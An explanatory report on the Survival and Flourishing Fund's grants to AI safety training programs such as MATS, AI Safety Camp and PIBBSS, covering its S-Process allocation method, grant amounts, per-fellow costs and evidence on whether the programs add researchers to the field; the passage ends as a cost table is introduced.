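# Survival and Flourishing Fund grants to AI safety training and field-building programs

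## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives, and how much has gone to training programs

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grant rounds for a few wealthy donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. Most of the money now goes to AI safety, research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. Some of it pays for field-building, which is work meant to increase the number or skill of people in a field rather than do its research directly. Three training programs appear repeatedly in SFF's grant lists. MATS offers mentored research fellowships, AI Safety Camp assembles online research teams, and PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) brings scholars from other disciplines into AI safety.

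The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications, recruits people to evaluate them and advises donors on where to give. It started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that had received the money from Tallinn. Other donors have joined particular rounds, among them the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and the Future of Life Institute, but since 2021 most of the money has come from Tallinn. Because donors make the payments themselves, SFF's published lists show recommendations, a few of which fall through when a payment proves too difficult to arrange. Nearly all the recommendations are for general support, which a recipient can spend on any part of its work.

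The argument for funding training rather than paying researchers directly is that research groups can use more money only as fast as they can find people worth hiring, and one person who enters the field may contribute for decades. On the other hand, the payoff comes late, and some graduates would have entered the field without help. Tallinn publishes his philanthropic priorities, but SFF's evaluators decide how to weigh these arguments for each application. The way SFF combines their opinions has mattered a good deal to the training programs.

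### The S-Process

SFF combines the views of its evaluators, called Recommenders, through the S-Process, short for "simulation process". For each applicant, a Recommender draws a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do. The curve normally falls, since the first dollars keep a program running and later ones pay for extras. The donor, whom SFF calls the Funder, draws similar curves showing the value of giving each Recommender control of another dollar. According to the fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023), an algorithm then has the Recommenders take turns handing out money, each following their own curves. The Recommenders discuss the result, revise their numbers and run the algorithm again. The Funder can make final adjustments.

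To illustrate the effect of turn-taking, suppose a Funder has $400,000 and two Recommenders, Ana and Ben, are evaluating a training camp and a journal. They score the value of a dollar within each successive $100,000 of funding.

| Applicant and Recommender | 1st slice | 2nd slice | 3rd slice | 4th slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp, scored by Ana | 9 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Camp, scored by Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
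| Journal, scored by Ana | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Journal, scored by Ben | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

If the Funder trusts them equally, they alternate. Ana gives her first slice to the camp, since 9 is higher than 6, and Ben gives his to the journal. Ana gives her second slice to the camp too, since the camp's second slice (7) is still higher than the journal's (5). Ben gives his second to the journal, so each applicant gets $200,000. If the Funder instead defers to Ana for three slices and to Ben for one, with Ben going second, Ana also gives her last slice to the camp, since 6 is higher than 5. The camp then gets $300,000 and the journal gets $100,000.

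Averaging the two sets of scores gives a different answer. The camp's slices are now worth 4.5, 3.5 and 3, while the journal's are still worth 6, 5, 4 and 3. Of the four best slices, three go to the journal and one goes to the camp. Because of Ben's indifference, the camp gets half of what it would have received if the two had taken equal turns.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) intends its system to favor things that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over things that everyone likes, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). SFF also warns readers not to take the results as the group's average opinion.

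In 2024 SFF added a simulated evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which allocates a share of the money according to the average of all the evaluators' curves. Its grants show roughly what averaging would have done. It gave nothing to MATS, AI Safety Camp or PIBBSS in 2024 or 2025, though it controlled only $1.69 million in the first year and $3.58 million in the second, so a round run entirely on averages might have reached them further down the list. In 2025 it gave $116,000 to the Singapore AI Safety Hub and $87,000 to the ILINA Program, both smaller training efforts. But the three main programs have depended on having at least one evaluator who strongly supported them, and the evaluators change from round to round.

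### Tracks, Speculation Grants and Matching Pledges

Since 2024, SFF has divided its Recommenders into panels called tracks. Six Recommenders sit on the Main Track. Three sit on the Freedom Track, which looks for ways to prevent concentrations of authority, and three on the Fairness Track, which looks for ways to use AI to empower the disempowered. Applicants can flag themselves for a specialized track, but every Recommender may fund any eligible application.

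All of MATS's money in 2024 and 2025 came from the Main Track. AI Safety Camp's $200,000 in 2025 came entirely from the Freedom Track, as did $1,002,000 of the $1,014,000 for PIBBSS. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) notes that Recommenders crossed track boundaries so often that the labels lost much of their meaning, so a Freedom Track grant does not mean that SFF regards the recipient as a project about freedom. The track is a better clue to which Recommenders favored a grant. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who had also been a Recommender in 2021, sat on the Freedom Track in 2024 and 2025 with Nell Watson and a third person who stayed anonymous in both rounds. SFF does not publish individual scores, though Recommenders may release their own, so its list does not show which of the three backed PIBBSS.

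The size of that panel's budget also mattered. SFF had expected the Freedom Track to recommend between $2 million and $4 million in 2025, but it recommended $13.99 million. A million-dollar PIBBSS grant took about 7% of that total, whereas it would have taken at least a quarter of the planned budget.

A full round takes six to eight months, which is a long time for a program with a cohort to admit. Speculation Grants are SFF's faster route. Tallinn or an SFF advisor picks trusted individuals, called Speculators, and gives each a budget. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one of them, described receiving $200,000 to distribute to charities as he saw fit. Most recipients have the money within a month of approval. The grants also work as an entry ticket: the Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees consideration in a round only to applicants who have one, and over 95% of the applications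 evaluated in past rounds did. (That figure describes applications that reached the Recommenders. It says nothing about how many applicants a Speculator turned away.)

If the round later recommends more than an applicant's Speculation Grant, the applicant gets the difference, and if it recommends less, the applicant keeps the full early grant. In the most striking case, the S-Process recommended only $48,000 for MATS in the second half of 2023, and Lightspeed Grants, a parallel process also financed mostly by Tallinn, recommended $297,818. MATS already held a Speculation Grant of $885,000, which replaced both. The $48,000 is a less negative judgment than it looks, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) set its amounts after Lightspeed's and on top of them. Still, the faster Speculation Grant, the largest sum MATS has received through SFF, was roughly two and a half times the total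 of about $346,000 that the two slower processes recommended.

In 2025 SFF introduced Matching Pledges, in which the Funder promises money if the recipient raises outside donations by a deadline. The recipient picks the deadline and the rate, from 25 cents to $4 of Tallinn's money for each outside dollar. Applicants who accepted a pledge got a boost in the algorithm, which credited them for the outside money they would have to raise. SFF says the pledges are meant to diversify the funding landscape and make its grantees less dependent on SFF.

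Two of the three programs had to raise matching funds to receive their full 2025 recommendations. PIBBSS's $1,014,000 included a $20,000 Speculation Grant and a $994,000 pledge matched one to one, so it had to raise another $994,000 elsewhere by June 30, 2026 to claim the full amount. AI Safety Camp had $90,000 without conditions and $110,000 that it had to match by March 31, 2026. MATS had no matching pledge. SFF recommended roughly $1.5 million for the three programs in 2025, and 73% of it was conditional.

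### The amounts

The table below includes organizations that mainly prepare people for AI safety work or place them in it. It counts the whole of each grant, since general support cannot be divided by activity. It uses the Speculation Grant where that was the larger figure and counts Matching Pledges in full. "H1" and "H2" mark rounds in the first and second half of a year. The round totals come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and, for 2025, from that round's announcement.

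| Round | MATS | AI Safety Camp | PIBBSS | Other training programs | Whole round | Training share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021-H1 | – | – | – | AI Safety Support $200,000 | $9.76M | 2.1% |
| 2021-H2 | – | $130,000 | – | – | $9.61M | 1.4% |
| 2022-H1 | – | – | – | – | $8.06M | 0% |
| 2022-H2 | – | – | – | – | $10M | 0% |
| 2023-H1 | – | – | $460,000 | Arkose $683,000 | $21M | 5.4% |
| 2023-H2 | $885,000, plus $282,300 for MATS London | – | $186,000 | ENAIS $55,000; Catalyze Impact $30,000 | $21.29M | 6.8% |
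| 2024 | $639,000 | – | – | Apart Research $294,000; Impact Academy $72,000 | $19.86M | 5.1% |
| 2025 | $289,000 | $200,000 | $1,014,000 | ILINA $369,000; Singapore AI Safety Hub $336,000; Catalyze Impact $74,000 | $34.92M | 6.5% |
| Total | $2,095,300 | $330,000 | $1,660,000 | $2,113,000 | $134.5M | 4.6% |

MATS, AI Safety Camp and PIBBSS together account for about $4.09 million, or 3% of the total. If PIBBSS and AI Safety Camp had raised no matching money, that would drop to about $2.98 million. Including the other programs brings the sum to about $6.2 million, or 4.6%.

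Training programs got almost nothing in 2021 and nothing in 2022, but they have received between 5% and 7% of every round since 2023. No single program has had steady support, though. Each MATS grant has been smaller than the last. PIBBSS does not appear in the 2024 list, but it had the largest recommendation of any training program in 2025. AI Safety Camp went four years between entries in the lists.

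Most of SFF's AI money goes to work other than training programs. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, classified about $29 million of that year's $34.33 million in recommendations as AI and $2.5 million as biosecurity. The six training programs in the 2025 list total $2.28 million, around 8% of the AI portion. Research groups and policy organizations received much of the rest.

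The share going to training programs depends on which organizations count as training programs, which is debatable. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which runs fellowships for reporters, received $1.3 million over 2024 and 2025. Counting it raises the share from 4.6% to 5.6%. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs reasoning workshops that some safety researchers have attended, received $1.66 million over two earlier rounds, 2021-H1 and 2022-H2. Counting it instead gives 5.8%. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and a conference campus in Berkeley, received $5.85 million, nearly as much as all the training programs combined. Counting it alone raises the share to 9%, and counting all three raises it to 11.2%. Lightcone does help people enter the field, but the 4.6% figure excludes it because its main products are a website and a venue.

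Two smaller cases are closer calls and could reasonably be included. Talos Network, which trains people for European AI policy jobs, received $123,000 in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $347,000 for a collaboration with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, under whose name MATS first ran. Including both would bring the share to about 5%.

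The rounds before 2021 add little to the total. None of the three main programs appears in the lists for late 2019 or the second half of 2020. The closest match to a training grant in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) is $248,000 for the Research Scholars Programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Together, the 2019 and 2020 rounds gave out about $7.5 million.

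A larger gap is that the shares above exclude grants by SFF's Initiative Committee from both the numerator and the denominator. The committee has made grants since 2024 without taking applications. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page, Tallinn discusses candidates with the SFF advisors Andrew Critch and Eric Rogstad, and between two and five anonymous voters approve or reject them. A copy of SFF's homepage kept by the Longterm Wiki gives a total of $41 million for 2024, but that year's main round and a separate round for AI hardware safeguards account for only $24 million. The committee's grants probably make up most of the difference. The same page gives SFF's total since 2019 as $152 million. The three main programs' $4.09 million would be about 2.7% of that, assuming the committee gave them nothing.

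The table also does not cover the 2026 round. SFF planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million that year, including new rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, and it expected to announce the main results in September. Its grant list now includes 2026 entries, one of which is $203,000 for the Agent Foundations Field Network's technical research. Principles of Intelligence, the charity behind PIBBSS, is the receiving organization for the network, so the grant would not belong in PIBBSS's column.

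### Money through other funds, and SFF beside Coefficient Giving

Some of SFF's money reached training programs indirectly, through regrantors, which are funds that take in grants and pass the money on to recipients they choose. SFF's main regrantor has been the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to people and projects working on long-run risks. SFF recommended $675,000 for it in the first half of 2021. SFF's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists another $1,417,000, the largest recommendation of that round. In late 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund received $564,000 more through the S-Process and $197,659 through Lightspeed.

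The Long-Term Future Fund supported some of the same programs. It reportedly gave AI Safety Camp $85,000 in 2021 and MATS $316,000 in 2022, when neither program received anything directly from SFF. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) grant report also lists $60,000 for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. But the fund pooled Tallinn's money with that of many other donors, so nobody can trace his contributions to particular grants. The table omits these grants, which understates SFF's part by an unknown amount, but including them would credit SFF with other people's giving. The difference could be large for AI Safety Camp, because $85,000 is more than half of what SFF itself recommended for the camp in 2021.

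SFF is a mid-sized funder. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is much larger and gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. A training program that loses a Recommender's favor at SFF can seek funding from Coefficient Giving, whose own support would be harder to replace. The two sources have also begun to overlap, as some of SFF's 2026 entries list both Moskovitz and Tallinn as funders. If the amounts follow the order of the names, Moskovitz is paying the larger part, such as $166,000 of the $203,000 for the Agent Foundations Field Network.

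Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both men's wealth depends heavily on the value of AI companies. If so, a crash in AI stocks would shrink both fortunes at once, and the outside donors whom Matching Pledges are meant to attract might well be poorer too.

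## MATS and its mentored research fellowships

MATS pairs people who want to work on AI safety with experienced researchers and pays them to carry out a project together. SFF has recommended about $2.1 million for it, more than for any other training program, though Coefficient Giving provides most of MATS's funding.

MATS started around the end of 2021 at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative as ML Alignment Theory Scholars. The initials now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. Two charities, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and AI Safety Support, handled its money in the early years, and it became a charity of its own in 2024. MATS had 63 scholars and 20 mentors in the winter of 2023–24. It planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in the summer of 2026, according to its *Summer 2026* announcement, and went from two cohorts a year to three that autumn.

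### From application to job

Applicants choose among seven tracks, including experiments on AI models, policy, biosecurity and founding new organizations. The first application takes a few hours, according to MATS, and includes a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. People applying to the empirical track then take tests of coding skill and research judgment. Those who get through apply to "streams", each run by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. The mentors interview applicants, set them tasks and rank them. Applicants also rank the streams, and MATS uses both rankings to decide on offers.

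Of the 2,203 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026, 126 (5.7%) received offers, according to *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis that appears to use MATS's own records. A language model screened and scored the applications, which left 804 people for the mentors to consider. The mentors ranked 189 of them.

Fellows then spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project, usually in Berkeley or London. MATS offered its winter 2027 fellows $6,400 a month, along with housing, meals, travel and a computing budget.

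Over 80% of fellows get an extension of 6 to 12 months after the initial fellowship, with continued pay and mentoring, MATS said in 2026. Extensions depend on a mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review, according to *Applying to MATS*, a guide for applicants. The guide estimates that extensions make up about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the program, so most of the fellowship time that donors fund comes after the short fellowship MATS advertises. After the extension, fellows look for jobs at AI companies, government institutes and nonprofits, or start their own organizations.

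### What a fellow costs

MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists donations but not spending, so the cost per fellow can only be estimated. MATS received $20.9 million in cash donations in 2025. It was then taking about 100 fellows twice a year, so donations came to around $104,000 per fellow. Some of the money was probably meant for 2026, so this estimate could be too high.

The terms MATS offers suggest a similar amount. A fellow in summer 2027 will get a stipend of $19,200 and a computing budget of $24,000. A six-month extension at the autumn 2026 rates adds about $94,000 in stipend and computing. If 80% of fellows take the extension and everyone spends the full budget, the average is about $118,000, not counting housing, meals, travel and staff. Actual computing bills may be lower. An older grant is also consistent with this estimate. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program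 Extension* (2024) shows $709,567 for extensions for up to ten mentors and scholars, or at least $71,000 each.

At these prices, the $289,000 that SFF recommended in 2025 would pay for two or three fellows.

### The three SFF recommendations

More than half of SFF's money for MATS dates from the second half of 2023, when the $885,000 Speculation Grant replaced smaller amounts from Lightspeed Grants and the S-Process. Lightspeed paid in two installments, and under SFF's rules for that round a Speculation Grant replaced only the second. MATS's first installment was zero, so the Speculation Grant replaced the full Lightspeed amount. Orthogonal, a research group, by contrast kept a first installment of $438,000 on top of its $275,000 Speculation Grant. A separate Lightspeed grant of $282,300 for MATS London Ltd was not replaced, which brought the total for the round to $1,167,300.

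The $885,000 would have come to about $14,000 for each of the 63 scholars in the next cohort. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the receiving charity, transferred $1.5 million to the newly independent MATS in the first half of 2024, and that sum may have included some of SFF's money.

The two later recommendations, both from the Main Track, seem to have been paid. MATS lists the $289,000 under SFF's name in July 2025. For the year before, it lists $584,000 from Founders Pledge, a charity that passes on donors' money. This is very likely the rest of SFF's $639,000 recommendation, since it equals that amount minus the $55,000 Speculation Grant MATS already had.

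At least one Recommender, Nathan Labenz, has spoken publicly about supporting MATS. Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, sat on the Main Track in 2025. Introducing his January 2026 interview with Ryan Kidd of MATS, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he said he had backed the program both as a Recommender and as a small personal donor. He praised its list of mentors, the organizations its alumni had founded and how often he came across fellows' papers, but did not address what these people would have done without MATS. MATS was a sponsor of the podcast, though Labenz said the episode was not part of the sponsorship. The other publicly named members of the track that year were Malo Bourgon, Nate Soares and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, any of whom may also have supported the grant.

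### What the alumni are doing

In December 2026 MATS reported that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni were working in AI alignment, transparency and security, but gave no survey method or response rate. It also counted more than 215 research publications over four years, with over 17,000 citations.

MATS had earlier said that 80% of those who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, more than 200 of them at places such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research and METR. The fall to 75% may not mean much, because the newer figure includes another year of graduates, some of whom may still be looking for work, and MATS worded its description of the field differently each time.

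About 10% of the pre-2025 alumni had co-founded an organization or company. The best known are Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and Timaeus, which studies how a model's internal structure develops during training. SFF has funded both. Apollo received recommendations for about $1.13 million and Timaeus for about $1.07 million in the rounds from late 2023 to 2025, including Lightspeed's share. The combined total is slightly more than MATS received. If MATS deserves credit for these organizations, some of the benefit of SFF's grant to MATS depended on later funding from SFF and others.

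The most recent survey with a known number of respondents is from the third quarter of 2025, when 123 MATS alumni responded. By MATS's count, the program had trained 446 fellows by around the end of that year, so the response rate was roughly a quarter. The survey was voluntary. *MATS fellow selection — cross-part analysis* (2026), from the same unsigned set of analyses, warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and suggests treating the results as an upper bound.

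The survey is more useful as evidence of what alumni thought MATS had done for them. Alumni mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a reference from a mentor 21 times. Credentials and contacts together came up more than twice as often as skills. Those credentials and contacts are still useful, because an employer who trusts a mentor's reference saves time on hiring. But a résumé line can also help one candidate beat another for a job that somebody would have filled anyway.

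### Selection or training?

MATS accepts 6% of its applicants, so the people it admits would probably do well even if it taught them nothing. Its effect depends on how many of them would be working in AI safety by now without the program.

MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024 and received 72 responses, a response rate of 46%. 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. 10% said MATS had sped up publication by more than six months, and another 14% said it had done so by one to six months. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, said the organization would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus thought that Timaeus's research agenda would probably have come about anyway, but more than a year later.

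"Possibly" is a weak answer, however, and combining it with "probably" hides how many fellows were confident. In the same survey, 30% said they would have attended without a stipend. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) calls this perhaps the most important result, since people willing to do a fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field without one. That is plausible, but these fellows may also have been willing to work unpaid because they expected to gain a lot from the program and had no better option.

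Kidd answers that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety careers faster. He argues that the best applicants would take a full-time safety job if they had one, because MATS pays less and carries less prestige. In an earlier comment, he noted that many rejected applicants were also capable researchers or engineers who could not find better options. He thinks that without MATS, a junior researcher would realistically get a grant, move to a research hub and hope to find a mentor. If he is right, the program may save people a year or so of searching. That would matter a lot if powerful AI is close, but it is a smaller benefit than adding a researcher who would otherwise never have joined the field.

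A fellow who would not have entered the field without MATS may still not add to it because, as Thomas-Walters points out, the employer might otherwise have found someone equally good for the job. Fellows cannot know whether this is true, so MATS would have to ask their employers.

Comparing fellows with rejected applicants would help with the first part of the problem. Thomas-Walters checked 17 AI safety training programs, including MATS, and found that none had published such a comparison. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which collected more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, also left open how many would have entered the field anyway. Thomas-Walters proposes tracking what happened to applicants just above and just below the acceptance cutoff, who should be about equally able. If those just above it did much better afterward, the program probably made the difference.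 Since employment and publications are mostly public, MATS could do this without running a survey or changing its admissions process.

MATS could readily compare the 126 people who received offers for summer 2026 with the 63 whom mentors ranked but who ended up on the waiting list. Suppose 75% of those with offers are working in AI safety 18 months later. If only 55% of the waiting list are, chance alone would rarely produce such a wide gap. If 65% are, chance could easily explain the gap, and MATS would need to combine about four cohorts to detect a difference of that size reliably.

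Part of any gap would still reflect the mentors' judgment, since they preferred the people who got offers. Some evidence suggests that their preferences are a weak guide to how fellows perform. In three earlier cohorts, applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows, according to the unsigned MATS analysis. A standard coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did in the program. However, mentors rated only people MATS had accepted, so the ratings provide little evidence about the weakest applicants. The comparison would also miss any outsized effect on the few strongest fellows, who are well above the acceptance line.

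Kidd has objected to a stricter test, in which MATS would choose at random among its best applicants, arguing that time is short and even slightly worse choices could have serious consequences. That objection does not apply to looking up past applicants. Kidd also says that Coefficient Giving has studied MATS's impact in detail, but Coefficient Giving has not published the results.

### Training people for the AI companies

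Many MATS alumni go to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which build some of the most powerful AI systems. Some people in the field consider these companies the main source of AI risk and doubt that charity should train staff for them. The companies can also pay for their own recruitment more easily than nonprofits can.

Joining a safety team does not fully answer the objection, because safety research can make AI products more useful and so help a company expand. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's ratings to train a model's responses. It made chatbots better behaved and much easier to sell, and people still disagree about whether it has reduced the danger.

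MATS counts safety jobs at these companies as successes, and Kidd has credited the program with one hire at Anthropic. The argument for such jobs is that employees can work on models that outsiders cannot study and can influence how those models are trained. Few alumni are known to have moved into making AI more capable. In its 2024 analysis, MATS found three who put their work in that category. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and the third was at an incubator for startups meant to improve safety.

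Three is reassuringly few, but fewer than half of the alumni had replied, and those who had left safety work may have been less likely to reply. The 75% figure from 2026 also doesn't account for the other quarter of alumni. MATS could settle much of this by publishing how many alumni work at each company and on which kind of team.

The companies also help run the program. Their employees serve as mentors, and the companies have donated computing credits and software access, including an estimated $120,000 worth from OpenAI in March 2026. These gifts are small compared with the cash donations. The mentors matter much more, because they choose the fellows and largely decide what the fellows work on.

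### Whether mentors or money limit growth

Kidd has described mentors as scarce, which would limit how much growth extra money can buy. Between winter 2023–24 and summer 2026, however, the number of mentors rose fivefold while cohorts about doubled in size, so the number of scholars per mentor fell from roughly three to 1.2.

Mentors are still selective, and ranked fewer than a quarter of the 804 people whose applications reached them that summer. The 63 people on the waiting list were the clearest candidates for extra places, and admitting them would have enlarged the cohort by half. More funding might have made this possible, if their mentors had time to supervise more people. Admitting many more than that would have required new mentors or lower standards.

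When raising funds for 2026, Kidd called MATS "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" but wanted more money for an autumn cohort, larger summer and winter cohorts, and a residency of one to two years. The autumn cohort and the larger summer cohort went ahead, so a lack of funding does not seem to have held back those parts of the plan.

The number of jobs may be a tighter limit than either. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that between 2,000 and 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. Żurek thinks the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers, grantmakers and people who can build organizations. If so, another junior researcher is worth less now than when SFF made its first grant to MATS. MATS's *Autumn 2026* program introduced a founding and field-building track that is aimed more closely at this shortage.

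### SFF's share of the credit

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, supported MATS from the start. For the third cohort alone, it recommended $1,538,000 through AI Safety Support and $2,047,268 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The total, $3.59 million, is 1.7 times what SFF has recommended for MATS in all its rounds combined. SFF gave MATS nothing directly at that time, but the Long-Term Future Fund, which Tallinn partly funded, did support it.

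The table adds Open Philanthropy's $1,008,127 for the second cohort and $1,240,840 for the fourth. The 2024 figure combines the direct gifts that MATS lists with money sent through AI Safety Support, most of which appears in Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024).

| Year | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | SFF, including Lightspeed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $4.59M | – |
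| 2023 | at least $1.24M | $1.17M |
| 2024 | $7.13M | $0.64M |
| 2025 | $20.01M | $0.29M |
| Total | at least $32.98M | $2.10M |

The first column leaves out grants from November 2021 and November 2023 and a separate grant for the fourth cohort, so SFF's share of the two funders' combined total is at most 6%. In 2025 it was 1.4%. If credit is divided in proportion to funding, SFF accounts for about three of that year's roughly 200 fellows.

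The effect of SFF's grants depends on what MATS would have done without them. The $885,000 from 2023 is the most likely to have made a difference, because MATS was much smaller then and the money could pay for a noticeable part of a cohort. By 2025, Coefficient Giving was giving MATS 69 times as much as SFF was, and could have replaced SFF's grant by increasing its own by less than 2%.

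## AI Safety Camp and its online research teams

AI Safety Camp runs part-time projects online, and most participants are unpaid. SFF has made two recommendations for it, $130,000 in 2021 and $200,000 in 2025. These amounts would be very small relative to MATS's budget, but a whole edition of the camp costs less than $200,000, so SFF's decisions have had much more influence on whether the camp could continue than on whether MATS could.

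### How a camp works

Linda Linsefors, who has a PhD in physics, started the camp in 2018 and ran it for years with Remmelt Ellen. Would-be project leads choose their own topics and send in proposals each September, which the organizers help improve before deciding which to accept. Other people apply to join the accepted projects in November, and each lead interviews applicants and picks a team. The teams work from mid-January to mid-April, according to the timetable in Linsefors's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* (2024). Everyone is expected to work about ten hours a week.

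AI Safety Camp requires leads to have some research experience, but one year of a PhD or a previous edition of the camp is enough. Leads are therefore much less experienced than MATS mentors, and some are learning on the job. Linsefors argues that planning and running a single project is easier than general mentoring, and that the camp can grow because it doesn't compete for well-known researchers' time.

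The camp is also much easier to get into than MATS, which makes offers to about 6% of applicants. About 245 people applied for the camp's 2024 edition, and the organizers counted 130 participants at the start and 159 at the end, so roughly half of applicants got a place. Students and people with full-time jobs can join from any country, so they can find out whether they like the work without moving or giving up their studies or job.

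The 2025 edition cost $189,000, according to Ellen: $110,000 for three organizers' salaries, $76,000 for stipends and $3,000 for software and expenses. If it had as many participants as the year before, it cost about $1,200 per participant, or around 1% of the estimated cost of a MATS fellow. The difference per hour of work is closer to tenfold, because MATS fellows work full-time and most stay for at least another six months.

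### How the camp survived without SFF

The camp's income has always been erratic. It ran its third and fourth editions, which Ellen considers the worst, on very little money. In 2021 it received $85,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, $35,000 from another funder, and then $130,000 from SFF.

Some of AI Safety Camp's later grants came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. The organizers froze $255,000 in case FTX's creditors demanded it back. In June 2023 they froze a year of salary for three staff, and the operations coordinator left. Linsefors and Ellen ran the 2024 edition as volunteers. The camp's funding case from December 2023 mentions $99,000 left from SFF, which the organizers could spend only on stipends. SFF had listed its 2021 grant as general support, and it is unclear where the stipend restriction came from.

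The camp had few other funding options. Open Philanthropy rejected a request to replace the FTX money, and the organizers did not apply to its regular programs because they thought the camp was a poor fit. Ellen also admitted that his public attacks on Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies had not helped.

In January 2024 the organizers published an appeal, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. The camp asked for at least $28,000 through Manifund, a website where donors fund projects publicly. By April it had enough to pay Linsefors and Ellen for one more edition. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen reported that the camp raised $65,500 on Manifund and $7,500 from other private donors over about a year. The camp also received $30,000 from SFF's Speculators.

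That $30,000 does not appear in SFF's 2024 list because the main round recommended nothing for the camp. Ellen received one enthusiastic piece of feedback and was also told that SFF had around 100 projects to consider and that funding had become tighter. SFF supported the camp between 2021 and 2025, though less than the organizers had hoped.

These sources total $103,000, well short of the $189,000 the 2025 edition cost. Ellen wrote in 2024 that the organizers had found money for their salaries and back pay, but did not say where it came from. For the 2026 edition, they asked for up to $300,000 on Manifund and raised about $45,000. That was enough for a basic version, and AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* page lists 27 public projects. Linsefors stepped down from organizing, saying she was tired of it but still thought the camp was great. Ellen continued with Robert Kralisch, an independent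 alignment researcher.

### The 2025 grant and the matching deadline

Both of the Freedom Track's publicly named Recommenders had praised the camp before SFF announced the $200,000 grant. Zvi Mowshowitz, relying on what others said, had called it "the gold standard for this type of thing" and said he would start there if he were to back a program for bringing in new talent. The camp had supported Nell Watson's own projects over several editions, and she gave it $200 in early 2025. It is unclear how much either of them or the track's anonymous Recommender influenced the grant.

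Both had also been on the track in 2024, when the camp received no main grant. The track may simply have had more money to give in 2025.

The unconditional $90,000 included a $20,000 Speculation Grant that the camp had already received. To claim the other $110,000, it had to raise matching donations by March 31, 2026. AI Safety Camp's donation page showed $20,000 raised toward the match, and in January 2026 Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* reported that up to $90,000 was still unclaimed. A $40,000 donation arrived on Manifund around then, after which AI Safety Camp said that up to $50,000 remained.

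Ellen's Manifund account shows only $290 more for the 2027 edition before the deadline. Unless someone made a large donation elsewhere, the camp claimed about $60,000 of the pledge, and the 2025 recommendation was worth about $150,000 in practice.

One donor gave two-thirds of the known outside money. That donation nearly equaled everything the camp had raised on Manifund for the previous edition, so the match may well have helped, but it did not give the camp a broad base of supporters.

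The organizers planned to spend SFF's matching money on stipends for people in low-income countries, team expenses and a $10,000 raise in salaries. They had earlier warned prospective leads that there was no money for stipends in 2026. The outside donations were for future salaries.

### The Arb assessment

The best evidence about the camp's effects comes from an assessment by Arb Research, a consultancy that the organizers paid $10,000. Holton and Yagudin published it in January 2024. Sam Holton, the main evaluator, had no connection with the camp, but Arb's directors were alumni and the organizers commented on a draft. Holton and Yagudin use Gavin Leech, one of those directors, as their example of a typical researcher produced by the camp.

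Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 people who had attended the fourth, fifth and sixth editions, which were all online. Not counting camp projects, 21 of them had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before. The evaluators then excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

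They also surveyed participants from every edition, and 24 replied, about a tenth of the total. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight more said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. Based on both sources, Holton estimated with 70% confidence that 5% to 10% of participants become safety researchers who would not otherwise have done so.

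The cost per new researcher depends on this percentage and on the camp's budget. Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants a year and a budget between $60,000 and $300,000. The first two rows of the table are their estimates, and the third uses a less favorable percentage.

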